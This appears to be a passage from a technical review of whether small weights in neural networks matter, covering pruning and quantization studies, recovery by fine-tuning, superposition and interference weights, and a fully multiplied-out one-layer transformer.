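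Some of the comparisons are also weak tests of difficulty. Three tasks would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and two tasks would do so half the time. Varying the amount of fine-tuning data changes both how hard the task is and how well a pruned model recovers.

### Other ways of disturbing the weights

Yin and colleagues compared pruning with other kinds of compression, including quantization (storing weights with fewer bits), for which they used a method called GPTQ. They measured how consistently performance fell as compression increased, on a scale where 1 means it fell at every step. On TriviaQA with the shortest passages, pruning scored 0.99 and quantization 0.32. With no passage, the scores were 1.00 and 0.80. Quantization sometimes improved performance, and it did not clearly separate easy tasks from hard ones.

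They take this contrast as a sign that small weights have a special role. But pruning disturbs a network more than quantization that saves the same amount of storage. When normally distributed weights are rounded to the nearest of 15 evenly spaced values between −3 and 3 standard deviations, which is roughly what 4 bits allow, the average squared rounding error is the square of the spacing divided by 12, or about 1.5% of the average squared weight. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equal in size, the error in a neuron's sum is about 12%. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves 75% of the storage. Removing the smallest 75% of the weights saves the same amount but causes an error of about 53%.

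Rounding weights to 3 bits, with seven possible values, raises the rounding error to about 29%, close to the 27% error from removing the smaller half of the weights. It also sets about 38% of the weights to zero, so much of its effect may overlap with magnitude pruning. GPTQ does less damage than plain rounding because it adjusts other weights to compensate. A fair comparison of pruning and quantization would match them by how much they change each layer's outputs.

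Stronger quantization can also hurt performance on difficult tasks. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues found 8-bit quantization nearly harmless to reasoning models, while 4-bit settings significantly reduced performance, especially on complex tasks.

Hooker and colleagues also concluded that quantization spreads damage more evenly across classes than pruning does, but their figures do not support this when average accuracy is matched. A form of 8-bit quantization and 30% pruning both left average accuracy at 76.46%, and the quantization affected 119 classes while the pruning affected only 68. They had compared the same quantization with 90% pruning, which affected 637 classes.

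Low-rank compression is a better control for the role of small weights because it alters weights of every size, approximating each matrix by a sum of its strongest simple patterns. When Yin and colleagues applied it to Vicuna-7B, performance fell nearly as steadily as with pruning, with scores from 0.90 to 0.96. They described it as behaving more like pruning than quantization. Performance can therefore decline steadily even when the compression method does not target small weights.

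### What retraining can and cannot restore

Yin and colleagues' better evidence comes from fine-tuning RoBERTa models in four ways. In the first, they trained all the weights as usual. In the second, they froze the small weights at their existing values and trained the rest. In the third and fourth, they set the small weights to zero, then either kept them there or let them grow back during fine-tuning.

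Models that kept the original small weights did better than models that had them removed, even when training could make the removed weights nonzero again. Freezing the smallest 90% of the weights at their original values did no harm on three easier tasks, and freezing up to 70% made no noticeable difference on three harder ones. The small weights' existing values evidently mattered more than the ability to change them.

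The damage to harder tasks is good evidence that the small weights do something, but it doesn't show what they do. If 200 small weights have inputs that hardly vary, they add a nearly constant amount to a neuron's sum. Removing them could disrupt the neuron badly, even though they carried no knowledge about any task. Fine-tuning should easily correct a constant shift by changing the constant b that the neuron adds to its sum. Since fine-tuning did not repair the damage to harder tasks, the small weights probably contributed something that varied with the input.

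*Compressing BERT* (Gordon, Duh and Andrews, 2020) had already separated the effect of losing a weight's value from the effect of losing a weight that training could use. Gordon, Duh and Andrews took BERT-Base, an earlier model similar to RoBERTa, and removed the smallest 0% to 90% of the weights in each matrix. They then continued the model's pre-training on Wikipedia and books before fine-tuning it on five GLUE tasks. They kept the removed weights at zero in one version and let fine-tuning change them in another.

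Removing the smallest 30% to 40% of the weights had no effect on how well BERT predicted text or on the five tasks. Between 40% and 60%, performance fell by the same amount whether or not the removed weights could grow back, so the loss came from deleting what the weights had learned, not from having fewer weights to train. From 70% upwards, letting the weights grow back helped, mostly on the two tasks with the most training data, but it did not restore full accuracy.

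The damage also differed between tasks. Removing another 30% of BERT's weights lowered its score by about 1 percentage point on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and by about 10 points on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Gordon and colleagues note that this may be because CoLA relies more on the original training or because QQP has more data of its own. CoLA is also the harder task by Yin and colleagues' comparison with human performance.

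BERT could lose 30% to 40% of its weights without harm, while Vicuna-7B could lose 14% at best. These results conflict less than they seem to, because BERT had 100,000 training steps in which its remaining weights could compensate for the removed ones, and Vicuna had none.

Yin and colleagues call the damage to hard tasks irreversible, but they showed only that their fine-tuning did not undo it. Gordon and colleagues say fine-tuning cannot replace deleted information because fine-tuning data cover much less than the text from which the model originally learned. When Sun and colleagues trained a pruned LLaMA-7B further, it regained most of its lost ability to predict text.

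### Facts and information in the prompt

In several of Yin and colleagues' harder settings, the prompt also lacks worked examples or a passage that contains the answer, so the model has to rely more on what it learned in training. Pruning might therefore damage stored facts first, whether or not the questions are difficult.

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested which abilities pruning damages first in four OPT and LLaMA models of 13 to 33 billion parameters. They pruned the models with SparseGPT and recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy on each task fell by more than 5% of its original value.

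| Task | Sparsity within the 5% limit |
|---|---|
| Recall a fact, TriviaQA | 30% |
| Recall a fact, WebQuestions | 40% |
| Find the answer in a passage, TriviaQA | 50% |
| Find the answer in a passage, NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Follow a passage that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learn a simple classification rule from examples | 60% |

The two TriviaQA rows are the most useful comparison because their questions come from the same collection. The models could lose half their weights when the prompt supplied the evidence, compared with 30% when it didn't. The test with contradictory passages may make the pruned models look better than they are, since a model that has partly forgotten the real fact has less to override. The models could also still learn a classification rule at 60% sparsity, and that test doesn't have this problem.

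These results support the idea that a large share of a model's weights helps to store facts, although SparseGPT doesn't simply remove the smallest weights. Smaller dense models also recalled fewer facts than larger ones but used information in the prompt almost as well. Fact recall therefore seems to depend on how many weights a model has, but this doesn't show that the small ones matter in particular. Facts could still occupy many weights, including a good part of the long tail of small ones.

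*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about models that write out long chains of reasoning. It compared two such models on MuSiQue, a test that requires remembered facts. The Qwen model, the smaller of the two, reasoned better than the Llama model but did much worse on MuSiQue. Pruning also damaged remembered knowledge more than quantization did.

### Wrong answers from a model that still has the right one

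A pruned model may still contain a fact that it fails to recall. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to remove half of Qwen3-8B's weights and tested the model in nine languages. They focused on questions that the dense model could answer both in writing and by choosing from four options. After pruning, the model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

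In such cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among about 152,000 tokens, so a model that always writes the most likely token will miss it, but sampling more widely may find it. On a subset of the questions, accuracy when always choosing the most likely token fell from 46.9% to 37.8% after pruning. The share of questions with at least one right answer in ten random samples barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. In Swahili, adding one worked example to the prompt cut the accuracy loss from pruning from 23.5 percentage points to 5.5.

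Wen and colleagues describe these answers as demoted rather than erased. But their prompts included a passage to read, so the questions mainly tested whether the model could extract an answer and write it down, and tested its memory for facts much less. Some of the errors were also mild. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the dense model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which was scored as wrong although it is only less precise. The worked example may have helped partly by showing what form of answer to give.

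The result casts doubt on Jin and colleagues' figures for fact recall, which count only exact answers. Some of the facts that their pruned models failed to produce may also have ranked near the top of the models' candidate answers. But a drop in ranking doesn't explain all of the loss, because smaller Qwen3 models lost at least as much accuracy on multiple-choice questions as on written answers.

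Long reasoning can fail for another reason. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several reasoning models, mostly with SparseGPT, and tested them on mathematics problems that the dense versions had solved. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Outcome | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
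| Finished with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Never finished | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Nearly all the extra failures were attempts that never finished. In about 41% of the unfinished attempts at 60% sparsity, the model had already produced the right answer, typically 13% of the way through. It then went on, often repeating itself, until it ran out of tokens. Even with four times as many tokens, almost none of the attempts succeeded.

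The pruned model could still detect when to stop reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues gave the model, at 60% sparsity, the dense model's reasoning up to the point where the dense model had stopped. The pruned model then assigned a probability above 92% to the marker that ends the reasoning. When it generated its own reasoning, it more often fell into loops before reaching such a point. Adding a fixed vector to its activations, without restoring any weights, made it finish more often and improved its accuracy. The vector came from the difference between attempts that finished and attempts that did not.

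This is strong evidence that part of the damage is disturbance, because a fixed vector could hardly have restored the mathematical skill if the deleted weights had held it. At 70% sparsity, the probability of the stopping marker fell to about 4%, so heavier pruning also damaged the ability to recognise a stopping point.

The sample text that SparseGPT uses also affects which abilities are damaged. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports that including the model's own reasoning in this text substantially reduced the loss of accuracy. Pruning by magnitude uses no sample text, so it does not have this effect.

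### Hard problems that survive pruning

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026) removed the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights from two reasoning models, then tested the models on two mathematics competitions, a broader set of mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. If small weights are vital to difficult tasks in general, removing even this modest share should harm performance on advanced mathematics.

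Qwen3-8B matched or beat its dense version on all four tests, even after losing 20% of its weights. The other model, s1.1-7B, tolerated losing 10% but did clearly worse at 20%. It then solved 64% of the broader set of mathematics problems, compared with 81% when the 20% to remove was selected with Wanda.

The evidence that pruning improved Qwen3-8B is weaker than the evidence that it did no harm. One of the competitions, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than 3 percentage points. Each result is an average of three runs. The largest gains also came under tight limits on reasoning length, where a pruned model could score better just by reaching an answer sooner.

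Still, these problems are much harder than most of those in Yin and colleagues' tests, and one model solved them as well as before with a fifth of its weights removed. This is evidence against a general rule that performance drops first on the hardest tasks. The prompt for a mathematics problem contains most of what is needed to solve it, so the result fits better with Jin and colleagues' finding that fact recall is the more fragile ability.

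### Where later training makes its changes

Small weights might also matter because later training changes them. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared weights before and after training in models from several developers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable answers left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

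Reinforcement learning changed small weights more often than chance would predict. Part of the reason is that these models store weights in bfloat16, which has finer steps for smaller numbers. Neighbouring values are about 0.0078 apart just above 1, but about 0.00006 apart near 0.01. Adding 0.001 therefore changes a stored weight of 0.01 but leaves a weight of 1 as it was, although the increase would affect a neuron's sum equally in both cases. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each change larger, most of the apparently untouched weights changed too.

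Rounding is only part of their explanation. They also approximated each matrix by its strongest patterns and called the largest entries of that approximation principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict. Many of the principal weights that did change had small actual values, which suggests that rounding does affect where changes become visible.

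They then tested which weights have to change during training. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they trained only the weights that were either small or not principal, about 70% of the total. Training followed nearly the same course as when all the weights could change, and the model reached similar accuracy. Training only the principal half gave the worst result. Reinforcement learning can evidently work without changing weights that are both large and principal. But the 70% included some large weights, so this does not show that changing only small weights is enough.

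Yin and colleagues found nearly the reverse for supervised fine-tuning, where freezing most of the small weights did little or no harm. Their test and the one by Zhu and colleagues concern different properties of a small weight. A model may depend on the weight's existing value, or further training may make use of changing that value, and neither implies the other.

A change to a small weight usually leaves it small. Gordon and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT changed less than 6% of the set of weights that magnitude pruning would remove. If reinforcement learning behaves similarly, magnitude pruning would delete many of the weights it had changed, and skills learned this way could be unusually fragile. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested this, because the former did not prune their models and the latter pruned DeepSeek models that had learned to reason by supervised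 fine-tuning.

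## How could polysemantic neurons hide structure in small weights?

InceptionV1's car detector combines wheels and windows, and its largest weights are easy to read. The car feature is much harder to find one layer later. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues report that the network's weights spread it over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another neuron devoted to cars. The network had already separated cars from other things before mixing them with dogs, so the mixing can't come from difficulty telling them apart. Olah and colleagues think it saves neurons for more important tasks. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together.

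Suppose the car neuron has a weight of 0.2 to each of 25 dog detectors, and each dog detector has a weight of 0.2 to the same neuron in a later layer (these numbers are invented). When the car neuron's activation is 1, each dog detector's sum rises by 0.2, and the later neuron's sum rises by 25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. Together, these connections have the same effect as a single weight of 1, though none of their weights is above 0.2. If the dog detectors also have weights of 0.8 on snouts and ears, someone who reads only their largest weights will miss their connection to the car neuron.

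Dogs also produce input to the later neuron. If a dog activates three of the detectors at a strength of 1, the later neuron receives 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Adding a constant of −0.6 cancels this input and leaves 0.4 of the signal from a car. The scheme works because a car produces a weak response in all 25 detectors, while a dog produces a strong response in only a few.

### How superposition works

A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can learn to use these extra directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. The overlap of two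 directions is the dot product of vectors of length 1 that point along them. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is typically about 1/64, or 0.016.

Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In the smallest case, two features share one dimension, with weights of 1 and −1, and b is zero. If only the first feature is active, at 1, then h is 1 and Wᵀh is (1, −1). ReLU changes the −1 to 0, so the output is (1, 0), which is correct. If both features are active at 1, they cancel, so h is 0 and the output is (0, 0). Sharing a dimension therefore helps only if the features are rarely active together.

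Five features can share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. ReLU sets the negative overlaps to zero. Adding a constant of −0.31 before the ReLU removes the positive overlaps too, but reduces the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features and about five dimensions, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were active all the time, the network represented only the most important ones. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them by using overlapping directions, starting with the less important features. A version without ReLU never used overlapping directions.

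Large networks have the same shortage of dimensions. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A network with 100 neurons and only ten features could represent each feature by a direction that involves all 100 neurons. Spreading the features over the neurons is enough to make the individual weights small, even when the directions don't overlap and the features therefore don't interfere with each other.

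### From spread features to spread connections

A note by Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) extends the idea from features to weights. Imagine a larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. Its weight from feature j in one layer to feature i in the next is the ideal weight W\*ᵢⱼ. In the real network, the two features are directions vⱼ and uᵢ, each of length 1, so the stored matrix has to be roughly

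W ≈ Σᵢⱼ W\*ᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each uᵢvⱼᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row p and column q is coordinate p of uᵢ times coordinate q of vⱼ. If both directions involve every neuron, each ideal weight contributes a little to every stored weight, so each stored weight is a sum of small contributions from many ideal weights. Anthropic's researchers call this weight superposition.

One can measure the connection between two features by multiplying the matrix by both directions, which gives their virtual weight:

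uᵢᵀWvⱼ = Σₖₗ W\*ₖₗ (uᵢ·uₖ)(vⱼ·vₗ)

The term with k = i and l = j is the ideal weight. Every other term is interference from another connection, scaled by how much that connection's features overlap with these two. If both overlaps are 0.1, another connection of strength 1 adds 0.01. If the other connection starts from the same feature as this one, one overlap is 1, so it adds 0.1. Most of the strong interference should therefore come from connections that share a feature with this one.

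The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that even someone who has found all the right features can't simply read off the connections between them, because each virtual weight mixes the intended connection with interference.

### A strong connection made of tiny shifts

As with the 200 small weights in the first example, N contributions of size e add up to N·e if their signs agree, but typically only to about √N·e if their signs are random. So in a large matrix, a connection can be strong even though its effect on each weight is tiny.

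Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and fill it with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/64, or about 0.016. Then choose two directions, u and v, whose coordinates are all 1/64 or −1/64, and add a connection of strength 4 between them:

W = Z + 4uvᵀ

Here Z is the random matrix. The connection shifts each entry up or down by 4 × 1/64 × 1/64, or about 0.001. That is a sixteenth of the standard deviation of the random entries, too small to notice in a single weight or in a histogram. The connection accounts for only 0.4% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

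The connection's contribution is, however, about 250 times larger than that of the random entries when the matrix is measured along the two directions. The virtual weight uᵀWv adds up all 16.8 million entries, each multiplied by 1/4,096 or −1/4,096. These signs match the signs of the connection's shifts, so the shifts' contributions are all positive and total 4. The random entries are typically 16 times larger than the shifts, but they mostly cancel and total about 0.016.

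The random part could also be meaningful. If 4,096 other connections of strength 1 had random, evenly spread directions, their pieces would add up to entries that follow a bell curve, also with a standard deviation of 1/64. A bell-shaped histogram, like those Si and colleagues reported for large models, is therefore poor evidence that the weights near zero are noise.

### What survives when the small entries go

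Magnitude pruning need not destroy such a connection, even though every piece of it is tiny. Pruning deletes entries whose total is small, but the connection shifts large and small entries alike, so the pieces in large entries remain.

To calculate how much of the connection survives, we first reverse the sign of every entry that it lowers. The random part looks the same as before, and the connection now raises every entry by the same small amount δ, which is 1/16 of a standard deviation. We then delete all entries between −t and t, with t also measured in standard deviations. The remaining part of the connection comes from two sources.

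Entries that stay outside the cut-off keep their shift. They make up a fraction P(|z| > t) of all entries, where z is normally distributed.

The shift also changes which entries survive. It moves a share of about φ(t)δ past the upper cut-off, where φ(t) is again the height of the bell curve at t. Each of these entries is now worth about t instead of 0. About the same share moves up past the lower cut-off, so pruning deletes entries that were worth about −t. Together, these changes add 2tφ(t)δ to the average entry. Dividing by δ gives

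share of the connection kept = P(|z| above t) + 2tφ(t)

If pruning deletes the smallest 50% of the entries, t is 0.674 and the share is 0.50 + 0.43, or about 93%. If it deletes the smallest 90%, t is 1.645 and the share is 0.10 + 0.34, or about 44%. The connection's strength falls from 4 to about 3.7 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, and in both it remains far above the noise along its two directions. Deleting the same number of entries at random would keep only 50% of the strength in the first case and 10% in the second.

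The second source explains why so much of the connection survives. After half of the entries are deleted, about 27% of all entries lie above the upper cut-off and about 23% below the lower one, whereas both figures would be 25% without the connection. At the 90% cut-off, this imbalance accounts for about three quarters of what is left of the connection.

The deleted half contains the other 7%, a connection of strength 0.29. That is about 70 times the noise these entries produce along the same directions, so the small weights carry a trace of the connection, though the large weights carry it much more strongly.

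*Spectral Properties of Elementwise-Transformed Spiked Matrices* (2023) proves a general version of this result. Its theorem is about applying a function separately to every entry of a large random matrix that contains a simple hidden pattern. Under suitable conditions, the main directions of the altered matrix behave as if the pattern had only become stronger or weaker. The function may have jumps, as magnitude pruning does at its cut-offs.

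When the entries are normally distributed, the share of the connection that survives equals the surviving share of the summed squares, but the two shares differ when the tails are heavier. The table repeats the calculation for the t-distributions used earlier, with the height of the t-distribution in place of the height of the bell curve.

| Distribution of the random entries | Lowest 50% deleted | Lowest 70% deleted | Lowest 90% deleted |
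|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | connection 93%; squares 93% | connection 78%; squares 78% | connection 44%; squares 44% |
| Student's t, 6 degrees of freedom | connection 91%; squares 95% | connection 74%; squares 83% | connection 37%; squares 54% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | connection 89%; squares 97% | connection 70%; squares 90% | connection 31%; squares 71% |

When the weights have a heavy-tailed distribution, the largest ones look more sufficient for this purpose than they are. In the last row, the largest tenth of the weights accounts for 71% of the summed squares but only 31% of the spread connection.

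The largest weights can even make a faint pattern harder to detect. *Detection problems in the spiked matrix models* (2023) shows that the best function to apply to each matrix entry when looking for a faint pattern in random noise is −g′/g, where g is the probability density of the noise. For normal noise, this is proportional to the entry itself, so no adjustment helps. For noise with a t-distribution, the function's magnitude peaks and then falls as entries get further from zero. The peak is at two standard deviations with 6 degrees of freedom, and at one with 3. Giving the most extreme weights less influence therefore helps reveal a faint, spread-out connection in such a matrix, because their size mostly reflects noise.

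### Where this calculation stops applying

The calculation assumes that the other entries are independent of each other and of the connection, that the connection is evenly spread, and that its shifts are small compared with the noise. A connection of strength 4 between only 64 neurons in each layer would shift each weight between them by 0.0625, or four standard deviations. These shifts would be easy to see, and pruning would leave nearly all of the connection in place. *Signal-Plus-Noise Decomposition of Nonlinear Spiked Random Matrix Models* (Moniri and Hassani, 2024) examines patterns whose strength grows with the size of the matrix. It shows that the form of the pattern after a function is applied to each entry changes abruptly at certain strengths, so a single rescaling factor no longer fully describes the effect.

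Trained matrices can also break the assumption that every part of the matrix has the same amount of noise. Suppose the weights of some neurons are all 100 times smaller than the rest. A connection that runs only through these neurons would lie entirely in small weights, and a single cut-off for the whole matrix would delete it. Ding found channels of uniformly small weights in some Qwen models, and these could contain such connections. Evenly spread connections, by contrast, can consist of tiny contributions without depending much on the small weights.

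Deleting the smaller half of the entries weakens the connection by 7%, but it also changes the rest of the neurons' sums, typically by 27% under the earlier assumptions about inputs. This change could reduce a network's accuracy even if all its important connections survived.

Finally, the calculation starts from known directions, which a researcher would have to find first. That is easy in this example, because a connection of 4 is about twice as strong as the largest that the random entries would produce between any two directions. The matrix's singular values, which measure its strongest patterns, would reveal the connection.

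### Real weights and interference weights

Nobody knows the ideal weights of a real network. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, therefore returned to the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, where the right answer is known:

y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network has 20 dimensions to represent 100 features, each active in 2% of the inputs. Its task is to copy its input. If it didn't have to compress the features into 20 dimensions, it could do this with 100 weights of 1, one from each feature to itself, and zeros everywhere else. We can compare this ideal with the matrix U = WᵀW, which contains the 10,000 virtual weights between the features.

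The 9,900 other weights cannot all be zero. U has at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 100 if every feature keeps its full strength. The squares of all the entries in U add up to the same total as the squares of its eigenvalues. That total is lowest when all 20 eigenvalues are 5, which gives 20 × 25 = 500. The diagonal accounts for 100 of that, so the squares of the other 9,900 entries add up to at least 400. If these entries are all the same size, each is at least 0.2. Many of them can be zero, but then the rest must be larger.

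In larger models, each interference weight can be much smaller. For 128,000 directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the same calculation gives a minimum overlap of about 0.015 per pair if the overlap is spread evenly over the billions of pairs.

Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value. The second depends on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Under this definition, a virtual weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

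The two definitions can disagree about the same weight. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7. The weight contains −0.3 of interference under the first definition, but all of it is real under the second, because removing it would make the network worse. The second definition also depends on having the right features. Olah and colleagues note that an otherwise useless weight can lower the loss slightly if a direction mixes in a little of another feature.

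To see whether real and interference weights differ in other ways, they trained the network twice from different random starting points and compared the virtual weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two. This makes sense because both networks had the same task but arranged the features differently in their 20 dimensions. These networks had stopped training early, which made them look more like real language models. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more regular but still did not agree.

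Agreement between two networks is useful evidence that a weight is real, but it can mislead because both networks may learn the same arrangement of features, and then their interference would also agree. Olah and colleagues encountered this problem when they designed a harder version of the experiment.

### When size does not tell them apart

In the copying network, real weights are mostly larger than interference weights, so a cut-off would separate them fairly well. Anthropic's researchers had seen a similar pattern in a small one-layer language model. They extracted features from it and calculated each feature's logit weights, which are its virtual weights to every token the model could produce next. For a feature that responds to Hebrew text, most logit weights clustered around zero, while the weights to Hebrew characters stood apart at higher values. When they trained a second model,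 the weights that stood apart agreed between the two models much better than those near zero.

Base64 is a way of writing binary data with ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. For a base64 feature, the logit weights to tokens typical of base64 overlapped in size with weights that looked like interference. Part of the overlap occurs because some correct weights are small. For example, the token "fr" can occur in a base64 string, but it is also a common abbreviation for French, so a model should raise its probability only moderately.

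Olah and colleagues point out that they measured how each weight affected the loss in the toy network, whereas in the language model, researchers judged the weights by whether the token matched their interpretation of the feature. A weight to an unexpected token could still have been useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has since measured the loss directly in a trained transformer and found helpful and harmful virtual weights at every size.

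To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues built a network with a less uniform task:

y = ReLU(Ax + c)

A is a fixed random matrix, and c is −0.1 for every output. A connects 128 input features to 128 output features, which form eight separate blocks. Within a block, about a tenth of the possible connections exist, with strengths between 0 and 1. If the blocks are equal in size, A has about 200 connections out of 16,384 possible ones. The trained network has to imitate A with only 16 dimensions in the middle, using one matrix to compress the features and another to expand them.

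About a tenth of the real connections have an ideal strength below 0.1, and interference can easily exceed that. In the trained network, the strengths of real connections and interference overlapped heavily. A cut-off would therefore miss many real connections if set high and let in a lot of interference if set low.

This shows that magnitude can fail to separate the two, but not how often that happens. Olah and colleagues had trouble finding a design with this property. Some designs produced two networks with the same arrangement of features. The design with separate blocks avoided this, but the overlap and the other properties they wanted did not all last when they trained the networks to completion.

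They then looked for ways to recognise real weights with less computation, because the exact methods don't scale. A model with 10 million features has 100 trillion possible virtual weights between them, far too many to remove one at a time. They tried using a weight's size, its average effect on the feature it leads to, a version of that average that counts effects on strongly active features more, and how often the weight has any effect. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

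Scoring each method by the total benefit of the weights it recovered made the results look much more promising than counting the real weights it found. Many of the missed weights presumably matter little. But this total adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so it ignores interactions between weights, as Le Cun and colleagues' saliency did.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested the joint effect on a toy network with 128 by 128 virtual weights. It ranked the weights in several ways, kept the top weights in each ranking and set the rest to zero. With the best ranking, the reduced network had a lower loss than the full one. Some of the deleted weights were therefore jointly raising the loss, as the idea of interference predicts. Other rankings worked poorly on the interference weights.

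### When interference is more than noise

Interference looks like noise in the toy networks partly because their features occur independently. Features of real images and texts often occur together, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference between such features can strengthen the signal. If wheels and bumpers usually appear together, for example, the wheel feature's activation can rightly raise the network's estimate of how likely a bumper is. Penalising large weights during training encourages such solutions when the network has few dimensions.

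Whether the weight from wheels to bumpers is interference depends on which of the two definitions is used. In a network that copies its input, the ideal value of this weight is zero, so all of the observed weight is interference under the first definition. Under the second, the weight is real if it lowers the loss.

Features that never occur together cause the opposite problem. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two sets of 100 features, with only one set active in any input. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. Such a weight pushes an absent feature's value further below zero, but ReLU sets negative values to zero anyway. So the weight can be among the largest virtual weights in the network and have almost no effect on ordinary inputs.

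Olah and colleagues also doubt that ideal weights add up, as the formula for weight superposition assumes. If the network has to double the two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions, the formula gives a weight of 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4, but a weight of 2 doubles both correctly. In this case, the right weight is the maximum of the two contributions, not their sum. The calculation for one spread connection still holds if a matrix contains one, but a trained network may not store its connections as separate pieces.

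They call all these results preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them. They are also unsure whether it is safe to ignore interference. They think it probably is in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as intended, but say this needs serious scrutiny.

Interference may matter most when someone tries to make a network fail. Suppose 10,000 features each have an interference weight of 0.01 or −0.01 to the same output. If the signs are random and all the features are active at strength 1, together they change the output by about 1. An attacker who could activate only the features with positive weights, about half of them, would change it by about 50. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, attackers can create such combinations even though ordinary inputs never contain them. A description of the network that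 leaves out these small weights could therefore be accurate on ordinary inputs but fail to explain an attack.

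## In a trained language model, do small weights help or only add noise?

Researchers can't compare a real language model's virtual weights with ideal ones, as they did in toy networks, but they can remove a virtual weight and see whether the model's predictions get better or worse. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this for a transformer small enough to multiply out completely. They found helpful and harmful weights of every size, and most weights of either kind made very little difference.

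### Multiplying out a one-layer transformer

The model has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its input can be up to 1,024 tokens long. Of its 2.9 million parameters, about 2.1 million are in two matrices, one that turns tokens into vectors and one that turns vectors back into logits, the scores for the next token. Turner and colleagues left out normalisation layers, so every direct effect through the residual stream is a fixed product of matrices.

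The neurons are likely to be polysemantic, so Turner and colleagues replaced them with a transcoder, a second network that learns to predict the neurons' combined output from their input. Transcoder features are each active on few tokens and are usually easier to interpret than neurons. This transcoder has 4,096 of them. Its predictions are imperfect, so they added the missing part of the output back at every token, without scoring it. The model with the transcoder therefore gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

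The model's virtual weights fall into six families. The families' sizes follow from the model's 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), 4,096 features, 4,096 logits and four heads.

| Family | What each weight describes | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | Direct effect of the current token or position on a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | Direct effect of the current token or position on a feature | 21.0 million |
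| Feature to logit | Effect of a feature on a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit through a head | Effect on a possible next token of an input that attention has moved | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature through a head | Effect on a feature of an input that attention has moved | 83.9 million |
| Query and key | How much one token or position attends to another | 104.9 million |

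The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of stored parameters.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how far the model's output probabilities would move if someone removed the weight:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[aᵀFa] = ½ E[Varₚ(a)], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here *a* lists how much the weight changes each logit, *p* lists the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and E averages over about 537 million tokens of text. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. Varₚ(a) is the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. If a weight raised every logit equally, this variance would be zero and the probabilities would stay the same, because they depend only on differences between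 logits.

The formula is simpler for a weight that leads straight to one logit, j, from a source with activation s:

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

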